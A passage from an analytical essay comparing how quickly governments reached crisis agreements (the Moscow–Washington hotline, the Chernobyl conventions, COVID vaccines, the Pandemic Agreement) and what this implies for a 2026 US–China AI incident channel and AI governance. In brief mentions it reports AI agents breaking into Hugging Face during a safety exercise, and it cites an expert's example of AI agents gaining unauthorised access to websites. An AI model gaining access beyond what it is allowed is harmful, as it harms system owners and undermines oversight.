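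The vaccines can be compared with dexamethasone, a cheap, old anti-inflammatory drug. In June 2020 a British trial found that it saved the lives of some very ill COVID-19 patients. According to Hallett, it had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021. It was off patent and hospitals in most countries already used it, so doctors could act on the result without waiting for governments to divide up the supply.

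### A hundred days next time?

In 2021 CEPI proposed that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That June, the G7 took up the idea and extended it to tests and treatments. A small body, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), has reported every year since then on progress towards this "100 Days Mission".

The goal is extremely ambitious. In 2020, day 100 was 19 April, only 34 days after Moderna gave its first trial dose. Pfizer and BioNTech took 105 days just to get from the start of their large trial to its first result. Working faster at each step would not be enough. Companies would have to develop and test vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak, so that they only needed to swap in the new virus's sequence. Regulators would probably also have to allow some use based on immune responses, before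 a large trial had counted enough cases. This might work for another coronavirus, but it would be much harder for a virus from a family that nobody had prepared for.

*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (IPPS, January 2026) warned that readiness was becoming more fragile. *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (IPPS, 2026) reported that research funding had fallen for most of the diseases and product types IPPS tracks, and that most candidates had not got past phase 1. Treatments were in the worst position. Funding for general vaccine technologies had held up better, but most of it came from the US government, which in August 2025 had begun cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

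CEPI is still preparing for future epidemics. It held an exercise in Seoul in February 2026 to rehearse a 100-day response, and it plans more drills with laboratories, manufacturers and regulators, mainly in poorer countries. It also wants those manufacturers to make vaccines routinely, so that their factories and staff are already in use when an epidemic begins. Governments set up a temporary secretariat to track this work, and it will close in March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders.

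## How quickly do rivals agree to warn each other after a scare?

COVAX depended on governments giving up doses that their own voters wanted. Sending a warning requires a government to give up much less, and rival governments have agreed quickly to exchange warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union had a direct line between their capitals ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but by late November neither had said it was working.

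| | Moscow–Washington hotline | Early Notification Convention | US-China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | October 1962: the Cuban missile crisis | 26 April 1986: a reactor explodes at Chernobyl | Spring 2026: alarm over the AI model Mythos |
| First serious draft | December 1962 (about 2 months) | July 1986 (about 3 months) | None published |
| Agreement | 20 June 1963 (about 8 months) | 26 September 1986 (5 months) | 25 September 2026 (about 5 months) |
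| Entry into force | On signature | 27 October 1986 (6 months) | None needed |
| First operation | 30 August 1963 (about 10 months) | 27 October 1986 (6 months), when the duty to notify began | Not announced |

The IAEA took 46 months to reach the same stage. As in the other cases, though, people had been working on all three ideas before the triggering event.

### The Moscow–Washington line

On 26 October 1962, during the missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy, offering to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The letter took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington, because staff at the US embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and send it in parts by telegraph. Before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey. Kennedy's advisers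 couldn't tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or someone had overruled him. On 28 October Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would remove the missiles, because that was faster than sending a letter.

The Soviet embassy in Washington was no better equipped. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle and hoping the man would ride straight to the office.

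American specialists had been suggesting a direct line for several years, and the United States had included rapid communication in a disarmament proposal in April 1962. In December it submitted a paper to the disarmament committee in Geneva that combined the line with more ambitious measures, including advance notice of large military movements and observation posts on each other's territory. The Soviet Union accepted the line in April 1963 but not the other measures. The two governments signed a short memorandum on 20 June, which needed no vote in the US Senate.

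The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones. Officials preferred text because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or say something hasty. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and operators tested the line every hour. The memorandum reserved the line for emergencies but did not define one, so each leader could decide when to use it.

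### Two conventions after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union told other countries nothing for almost three days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials traced the source to the east and asked Moscow about it, and Soviet media announced an accident that evening.

The IAEA already had guidelines for such a case. Its experts had written them after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. One set, published in 1984, covered mutual assistance and included model terms for questions such as who pays for foreign help and who is liable if it does damage. The other, published in 1985, covered reporting accidents across borders, including which events to report and what information to send. Both were voluntary, and the Soviet Union hadn't followed the guidelines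 on reporting.

On 5 May the leaders of the G7 called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and on 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an early warning system. A week later the IAEA's board asked for drafts of two conventions. Experts from more than sixty countries worked on them in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September. The experts could finish in under four weeks because they were mostly turning existing advice into obligations.

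The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to warn other countries immediately, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. The government must tell them what happened, when and where, then send further details such as the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps it has taken to protect people nearby. Each member also names a contact point, which must be available around the clock.

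The second convention, on assistance, is weaker. A country can ask any other member for help, and that member must promptly say whether it can provide any, but it can refuse.

The notification convention took effect thirty days after three states had consented to it, far fewer than the IAEA statute or the Montreal Protocol required. A warning is useful even between two countries, so there was no reason to wait for more states to join. Governments could also declare on signing that they would apply the convention provisionally.

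The drafters left out most of the difficult subjects. They set no radiation level above which a government must report and no deadline in hours. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional, although the five main nuclear powers said they would do it. Neither convention provides for inspections, penalties or compensation for the countries that Chernobyl had contaminated, and neither sets safety standards for building or running reactors. In response to Chernobyl, governments agreed on a duty to warn within five months, but they took eight years, until 1994, to adopt a convention with a general duty to run reactors safely. Even that convention relies on members to review one another's reports.

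### The channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency channel for AI in November 2023, at a summit near San Francisco. Follow-up talks in Geneva in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Soviet officials were similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan. In November 2024 the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but Sullivan found the incoming Trump administration uninterested in continuing the talks.

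The administration became interested in spring 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, unveiled Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems better than any before it. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. In July, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise. That incident came too late to have restarted the talks, though it may have added urgency.

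Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of regular trade talks, so they didn't have to set up a new forum, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

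The announcement came about five months after the alarm over Mythos and 34 months after the first discussion. It was less complete than the 1963 memorandum, which specified the equipment and the cable route. A person involved on the Chinese side said the two governments had left the specific issues for November because time had been very short, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian.

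In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side, said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release. In 2024, a dispute over chips had taken over the AI talks. On 16 November 2026, the US introduced new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but President Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen three days later (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

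Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

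It is not clear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave its date as the 27th, while Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, still described it only as set for November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government has described that conversation as the promised round. Neither has reported sending a message through the channel, testing it or naming an office for it, so for now the channel is best regarded as an agreement to build one.

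### What would count as an incident?

| | Hotline, 1963 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to send a message | Whenever a leader sees an emergency | After an accident that could affect another country's safety | Not stated |
| Who receives it | Operators, who pass it to the leader | Named contact points, on duty day and night | Not stated |
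| What it contains | Anything | A list of facts about the accident | Not stated |
| What the receiver must do | Deliver it promptly | Nothing specific, though the sender must answer requests for more information | Not stated |

The experts whom VOA, a US government broadcaster, interviewed expected different incidents to trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce frequent warnings about intrusions that hurt nobody, while Chan's could delay a warning until after the damage was done.

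Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel would be most useful when the victim can't tell which one has happened. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gave the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and saw no clear way for one government to assure the other that it wasn't attacking. That government would have to give a convincing explanation within hours, possibly about a private company's system.

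Governments can warn others only about incidents they know of. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Neither step requires an agreement with the other country, so each government could start before the talks resume.

### Why these promises come quickly

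Governments have very little to gain by holding out over a promise to communicate, so the war-of-attrition model would predict a quick deal. The line between Moscow and Washington worked in both directions and didn't change which country was stronger. Each government paid for its own equipment and its share of the cable. The December 1962 paper allows a fairly direct comparison, because it proposed both the line and observation posts, and Moscow accepted the line within four months but not the posts.

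These agreements also avoid inspection, and disagreement over inspection badly damaged the talks on atomic control. A government has to disclose information only after an accident, when other countries may find out anyway, as Sweden did.

Blame did surprisingly little to slow the conventions of 1986. The Soviet Union had caused the Chernobyl accident and then kept quiet about it, yet it was among the first to propose a duty to warn. The new rules applied to future accidents, and no country made Soviet payment for Chernobyl a condition of the deal. By signing, Gorbachev could appear cooperative while giving up little. A treaty on compensation would probably have taken much longer.

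With AI, the two sides benefit less equally. American companies have the most capable models, so the United States might have to send more of the warnings, and a useful warning could reveal what a model can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. But Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the talks. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

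### Use and silence

The hotline was first put to serious use on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said was a mistake. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, so that Soviet forces wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. The line was meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, though nobody can show that the Soviet Union would have reacted without Johnson's message.

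Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria. Leaders could also still mislead each other over the hotline. When President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government.

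The nuclear conventions have a mixed record too. After scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine in 1987, Brazil asked for help under the assistance convention, and specialists from several countries came. Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the IAEA in March 2011, but within a week the agency's head had flown to Tokyo to ask for faster and fuller information.

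In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country notified the IAEA of one. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the plant was the source. With no numerical threshold for reporting and no inspectors, other governments could have done little to rebut this argument.

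The closest precedent for an AI channel may be the one the United States and Russia set up in 2013 for cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. The message arrived, but Russian intelligence had hacked the Democratic Party months earlier, and WikiLeaks was already publishing the stolen emails.

China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

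## Which conditions explain the speed?

The quick agreements had several things in common, such as an existing draft or a powerful government that wanted a deal. But none of these is enough on its own if slow or failed negotiations had it too. The London Economic Conference of 1933 and the WHO's Pandemic Agreement are good tests because each followed a worldwide disaster and governments worked hard on both. The conference broke down after three weeks, and the Pandemic Agreement is still not in force almost seven years after the WHO declared an emergency.

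### London, 1933

By 1932 the Great Depression had hurt every large economy. World trade had shrunk by about a quarter in three years, according to *‘The establishment of a sound national economy’*, an account of economic policy in the period. James (2002), in *The Interwar Depression in an International Context*, traces how bank closures in Germany set off a run on the pound, which pushed Britain off the gold standard in September 1931. (Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price.)

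In July 1932, a meeting of European powers and Japan in Lausanne asked the League of Nations to call a world conference. Its task was to deal with all the remaining "economic and financial difficulties" behind the crisis, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. By 20 January 1933, a commission of experts had produced the League's *Draft annotated agenda* (1933), 37 pages on subjects including currencies, credit, prices and trade. The British prime minister told Parliament in February that the League was in charge of the conference (Hansard, 1933). The conference opened on 12 June. *‘The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers’* (2008) says that 65 countries came because the brief was so broad and appealing.

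President Roosevelt seemed to want a quick result when he told other heads of state on 16 May that the conference had to reach its conclusions quickly (Roosevelt, 1933, *Appeal for World Peace by Disarmament and for Relief from Economic Chaos*). He asked it to stabilise currencies, raise prices and free up trade, and warned that any strong nation that refused to cooperate could block progress. But he had taken the United States off gold in April, and the dollar had been falling since. A cheaper dollar helped American exporters and raised crop prices, which had collapsed.

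The main bargaining over currencies took place outside the conference, between American, British and French officials. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I* (1950) dates these talks from 30 May to 5 July. By 15 June the negotiators had a temporary plan to steady the dollar, the pound and the franc. When news of it leaked, the dollar rose and American share and commodity prices fell. Roosevelt rejected the plan on 17 June, although his negotiators had told him it was full of escape clauses. Roosevelt's *Wireless to the London Conference* (1933), dated 3 July, dismissed stabilisation as a "purely artificial and temporary experiment" and said that a sound economy at home mattered more to a country than the price of its currency.

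The delegates stayed until 27 July but reached no general agreement on currencies or tariffs. Smaller groups did reach agreements. Several governments signed a memorandum on silver in the last week of the conference, and wheat exporters and importers signed an agreement in August. The wheat agreement broke down within about a year when Argentina exceeded its export quota.

In June 1933 waiting seemed to be helping the United States, so under the war-of-attrition model it had no reason to concede. Keynes called Roosevelt's decision "magnificently right", and economists have since found that countries which left gold earlier generally recovered sooner. An agreement to hold the dollar up might therefore have slowed the American recovery, so it isn't clear that a quick deal would have left the world better off.

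Eichengreen (2011), in *International Policy Coordination*, thinks Roosevelt was only saying what other governments had already concluded. He reviews 150 years of monetary cooperation and argues that it is most likely when the subject is technical, procedures already exist, governments want to preserve an existing system, and they are on good terms. During an American banking panic in 1907, for example, the French and German central banks let gold flow to the Bank of England because they wanted the gold standard to survive. By 1933 there was no common system left to preserve, and each government blamed foreigners for the slump.

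Britain, France and the United States agreed to cooperate on exchange rates in September 1936, through separate statements that needed no ratification. France was devaluing by then too, so the three governments' interests had moved closer.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's member states decided on 1 December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, 22 months after the emergency began. They had a first full draft in February 2023, but missed their May 2024 deadline and extended it by up to a year. They adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. The United States had left the talks in January 2025, and says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

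Governments reached the 2025 pandemic agreement partly by leaving one of the hardest subjects, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, for a later annex. Under the planned system, a country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating drug companies would give the WHO access to vaccines, tests and treatments. Article 12 sets a target of 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that share free.

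Rich countries want to let companies and researchers use pathogens' genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that they would have no guarantee of getting anything in return, since nobody could tell which companies had used their data. Because companies can design mRNA vaccines from a sequence alone, a country gives up most of its bargaining power as soon as it publishes the sequence.

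The annex was due in May 2026, but that month negotiators asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In September they were still working out which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

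A ninth round of talks opened on 2 November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo, and ended on the 13th without a final text. Member states reported significant progress and planned three more rounds for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They now aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) notes that no country can ratify the agreement until member states settle the annex. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force.

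### Fourteen cases side by side

The table compares these two cases with the others, starting with the fastest. It gives the date of the trigger and the number of months from there to each of the other four dates. The remaining columns show whether seven conditions held:

- **Prior draft:** a usable plan or text existed before the trigger.
- **Forum:** governments already had a body with staff in which to act or negotiate.
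- **Core:** a dominant state or small group could settle the main points and wanted to.
- **Losses:** the crisis hurt all the main powers in broadly similar ways.
- **Narrow:** the agreement covered one limited task.
- **No ratification:** governments or officials could act, or change the rules, without new ratification.
- **Money:** the project had the money it needed, or needed very little.

| Case | Trigger | First draft | Agreed | In force | At work | Prior draft | Forum | Core | Losses | Narrow | No ratification | Money |
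|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed swap lines | Sep 2008 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear accident notification | Apr 1986 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | part | yes |
| Financial Stability Board | Sep 2008 | 2 | 6.5 | – | 9 | part | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Oct 1962 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
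| COVID-19 vaccines | Jan 2020 | – | 4 | – | 11 | part | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ozone adjustments, 1992 | May 1992 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| UN Charter | Oct 1943 | 9 | 20 | 24 | 26 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | part |
| Montreal Protocol | May 1985 | 18 | 28 | 43 | 47 | part | yes | part | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bretton Woods | Dec 1941 | 15 | 31 | 48 | 51 | part | no | yes | part | part | no | yes |
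| IMF voting reform | Sep 2008 | – | 27 | 88 | 88 | part | yes | part | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | 14 | 42 | not yet | not yet | part | yes | no | part | no | no | no |
| London conference | Jul 1932 | 6 | never | never | never | no | part | no | yes | no | part | no |
| Atomic control | Dec 1945 | 6 | never | never | never | no | part | no | no | no | no | – |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | never | never | never | never | no | no | no | part | yes | – | – |

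A dash means that a step wasn't needed, that it has no clear date, or that nobody tested the condition. The American–Chinese AI channel is left out because neither government has said it works.

The coding is a matter of judgement, and someone else could reasonably fill in many cells differently. WannaCry is coded as having no forum because Chatham House finds that no institution had jurisdiction over it. But a UN group of experts was discussing rules for cyberspace at the time and broke up a month later without an agreed report. The Pandemic Agreement is coded "part" for a prior draft because governments had agreed on a similar exchange for influenza viruses in 2011.

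Some of the dates are judgements too. For the vaccines, "agreed" means the announcement of Operation Warp Speed, since there was no agreement between governments. The ozone adjustments are timed from the latest date a government could have proposed them. Timing the Pandemic Agreement from the WHO's emergency declaration would add 22 months to its figures.

### Did the failures have the same conditions?

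Shared losses clearly aren't enough to produce speed. The Depression hurt all the main powers, and the 2008 financial crisis led to both the quickest case in the table and the IMF's voting reform, which took more than seven years.

An existing forum isn't enough to produce a quick agreement either. The WHO had a staff, an annual assembly and decades of experience with treaties and regulations, and its members still needed 42 months to agree on a text with a large gap in it. A forum seems to help more with starting work after an agreement. The Financial Stability Board, which inherited its staff, met within three months of the leaders' announcement, while the IMF and the World Bank first met 20 months after the Bretton Woods conference ended.

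Governments can also write a draft quickly and still fail to reach an agreement. The London conference had its agenda and the UN commission had the Baruch Plan within six months, while the Bretton Woods and Montreal negotiators took more than a year to reach the same stage. None of the failures had a complete draft before the trigger, but having one that early doesn't guarantee a fast negotiation. The Kigali Amendment had a complete draft from the start and still took seven and a half years to negotiate.

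Nearly all the fast cases had a narrow scope and ready money, but so did some slow ones. The Montreal Protocol was narrow, and Bretton Woods had American funding.

The power to act without ratification separates the fast cases from the slow ones better than most other conditions do, partly because skipping ratification saves the time it would take. Without the wait between agreement and entry into force, the UN would have started work after 22 months instead of 26, which would make it a fast case. But Bretton Woods would still have taken 34 months and the Montreal Protocol 32, because most of their time went on drafting and bargaining.

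All six fast cases had a willing state or small group at the centre, and none of the four cases at the bottom of the table did. But people usually judge whether a government was willing by whether it agreed. In May 1933 a careful observer would have called the United States willing, because its president had just asked the world for quick action on currencies. He refused seven weeks later. This condition is useful for prediction only if there is evidence of willingness from before the deal, such as money a government has already committed or a loss it will suffer if the talks fail.

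A combination of conditions fits the cases better than any single one. Every case at work within two years had a willing core and, at least in part, a narrow task and a way around ratification. No other case had all three. The currency plan of June 1933 suggests that a narrow task and a way around ratification aren't enough without a willing core. It was temporary, involved three countries and needed no treaty, but Roosevelt could still stop it alone.

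### Chatham House's four conditions

Chatham House compared the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and found four conditions in the successful response to the financial crisis:

- **Symmetric harm:** all the major economies suffered at the same time.
- **Existing capacity:** central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already there.
- **Clear knowledge:** officials understood how the panic was spreading.
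- **Concentrated authority:** a few officials could act without going through the usual veto points.

Chatham House concludes that the response to COVID-19 failed to meet these conditions. It points to the disputes over blame and to the WHO, which was already weak and had no enforcement powers.

The WannaCry attack encrypted files at more than a third of England's hospital trusts and cost the National Health Service £92 million. It exploited a known flaw, and governments later blamed a group linked to North Korea. Britain's new cyber security centre could coordinate the response because people respected its technical skill and the attack was small enough for experts to handle informally. Internationally, the attack mainly helped make clear that attacks on hospitals were unacceptable. Chatham House concludes that responses to narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate, but that political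 leaders may also forget such crises more easily.

The larger set of cases only partly supports these conditions. Harm was symmetric in 1933, but cooperation failed. It was largely asymmetric after Chernobyl, which contaminated Europe far more than America or Japan, yet governments still adopted the notification convention quickly. Symmetric harm probably matters more when an agreement has to divide burdens among countries, and a promise to send warnings creates few burdens to divide.

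Existing capacity is a better-supported explanation for the speed. The fast cases mostly used existing bodies, and Chatham House argues that crises speed up the use of such bodies but rarely create them. The UN and the IMF are important exceptions, though they took longer to build. Weak enforcement powers can't fully explain the WHO's trouble, because the Financial Stability Board has no enforcement powers.

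Governments seem to need less knowledge to act quickly than Chatham House's account implies. They signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating what had caused the ozone hole. Chatham House describes 2008 as a crisis that officials understood, but Eichengreen found economists and financial experts sharply divided in 2011, with some worried about giant banks and others about hedge funds. Central banks could act in 2008 because they only had to agree that other countries' banks were short of dollars. In 1933, governments disagreed about both the cause and the remedy.

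Concentrated authority fits the fast cases well. The Fed's committee, Kennedy, and Khrushchev could each commit their side without waiting for a legislature. But Roosevelt had just as much authority over the dollar, and he used it to reject an agreement. A leader who can ignore veto points can accept or reject an agreement quickly, so concentrated authority speeds up the decision without making agreement more likely.

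Chatham House's evidence can't show which of the four conditions matters most. It covers only three cases, and the two clearest differ on nearly every condition. If the financial crisis met all four and COVID-19 met hardly any, then any one of them could explain the difference in speed, or something else could.

### A failure of governance and a success in vaccines

Chatham House calls COVID-19 a warning to other fields, but the pandemic also produced the fastest new vaccines in history. Both descriptions fit because they concern different tasks. Developing a vaccine required a few willing governments with money and their own regulators, and one country's success didn't prevent another's. Sharing doses or writing rules for the next pandemic required many governments to accept terms that would burden some more than others. COVAX was an intermediate case, quick to set up but slow to deliver.

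The vaccines may also have made the treaty harder to negotiate. When governments decided to start talks in December 2021, most people in rich countries had had at least one injection, so delay was doing those countries much less harm than it had a year earlier. The talks then turned to who would get the next vaccine, which every government values highly. In the war-of-attrition model, both changes would lengthen the bargaining. This is a reason to negotiate the rules for sharing a vaccine before it exists.

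### What fourteen cases can't prove

All the failures in the table except WannaCry reached formal negotiations, so they are at least as unrepresentative as the famous successes. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises haven't reliably produced good governance but frequently produce governance of some kind. Testing the claim about frequency would require a list of crises that includes those after which governments did nothing.

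With so few cases, a condition can also look important by luck. If a condition has no effect on speed but holds in 80 per cent of all crises, the chance that it holds in all six fast cases is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. With seven such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one holds in all six cases is 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁷, or about 88 per cent. The problem is worse for combinations. Seven conditions can form 35 different sets of three, so finding one set that fits these cases is weak evidence that it would fit the next case.

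The fourteen rows aren't independent either. Three come from the 2008 crisis, two from COVID-19 and two from the ozone treaty. Whoever fills in the table also knows which crises produced a deal, which makes it tempting to find a willing leader in those cases. A stricter study would start from someone else's list of crises and have several people code the conditions before looking up the outcomes.

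Comparisons within a single crisis are more convincing, because the size of the shock and the state of relations between governments are roughly the same on both sides:

| Crisis | Quick | Slow or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | A direct line between capitals | Observation posts on each other's territory |
| Chernobyl | A duty to warn, in 5 months | A duty to run reactors safely, in 8 years |
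| 2008 financial crisis | Dollar loans between central banks, in days | New voting shares at the IMF, in 88 months |
| COVID-19 | Vaccines, in 11 months | The Pandemic Agreement, still not in force |

In each pair, the quick measure required governments to give up less control or money to one another. The severity of the crisis can't explain these differences. But governments probably started with the measures they expected to be easy, so a narrower proposal on a hard subject wouldn't necessarily have gone through as fast.

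## Which conditions could hold in an AI transition?

Governments facing a rapid AI transition would already have places to meet and legal ways to act without ratification. They could also prepare drafts, set aside money and define narrow tasks beforehand. It is much less likely that the leading AI powers would want to limit the technology, or that a crisis would hurt them all in similar ways.

| Condition | Where it stood in late 2026 | Outlook |
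|---|---|---|
| Forum | The UN had a scientific panel on AI and a series of dialogues, and several countries' AI security institutes worked together | Present, but weak |
| No ratification | Leaders could make non-binding deals, as the United States and China did over their AI channel | Present |
| Prior draft | Researchers had published treaty texts, but governments hadn't adopted any of them | Open to preparation |
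| Narrow task | Proposals ranged from emergency contacts to a single world project for building advanced AI | Open to preparation |
| Money | Companies had a great deal and public bodies very little | Open to preparation |
| Core | The United States and China could settle most questions between them, but each wanted to be ahead | Probably missing for limits on AI, perhaps present for warnings |
| Losses | These depend on the crisis | Probably missing |

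AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Neither they nor the UN bodies can make a company or a government do anything. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) recalls that when UN members discussed AI in 2024, they lacked both the will and the money for ambitious new institutions. The scientific panel first met in July 2026.

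### Drafts and crisis teams

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write "off-the-shelf" agreements now, so that leaders have a draft to work from in an emergency. Governments would settle each agreement's purpose and main duties in advance and draft the rest as modules, then choose the ones that suited the crisis when it came. They could also agree on "red lines" that trigger a procedure. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could oblige governments to share what they knew about the threat.

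Some crisis coordination needs no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis to market shocks caused by AI.

Under this plan, however, governments would put off questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until they came to approve the text. Disputes over these questions delayed or ended several of the older negotiations. The Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex on sharing, and the Baruch Plan failed largely over inspection and the order of steps. A draft that leaves these questions open might save weeks of work on wording but still require years of bargaining.

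Drafts should help most on subjects where governments have few benefits or burdens to divide. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines became two conventions after less than four weeks of drafting, partly because they covered matters such as which facts a warning should contain. Officials could write similar terms for AI, covering contact points, incident reports and visits by foreign experts.

Someone also has to use the drafts. Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI security institutes a formal role in a crisis, with staff close to political leaders and teams that could work across borders. They would also have governments adopt emergency powers that take effect when a defined trigger occurs, so that officials could demand data from a company or temporarily restrict an AI system, under court supervision. The role Britain's then-new cyber security centre played during WannaCry is an encouraging precedent.

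*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that an AI safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. Other governments would therefore have to trust its results. China had no official institute when the review was written, though researchers had found five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

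Test results can also be hard to interpret. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can. Luca Righetti, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, suggests working out what evidence would convince a sceptical politician, then designing a test to provide it. One example is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such trials take time, so governments would need to run them before a crisis.

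Scholefield and colleagues go further than Chatham House and propose a treaty under which the institutes could order a developer to pause. Governments would first have to give the institutes that power in national law.

### Could AI rules tighten as the ozone rules did?

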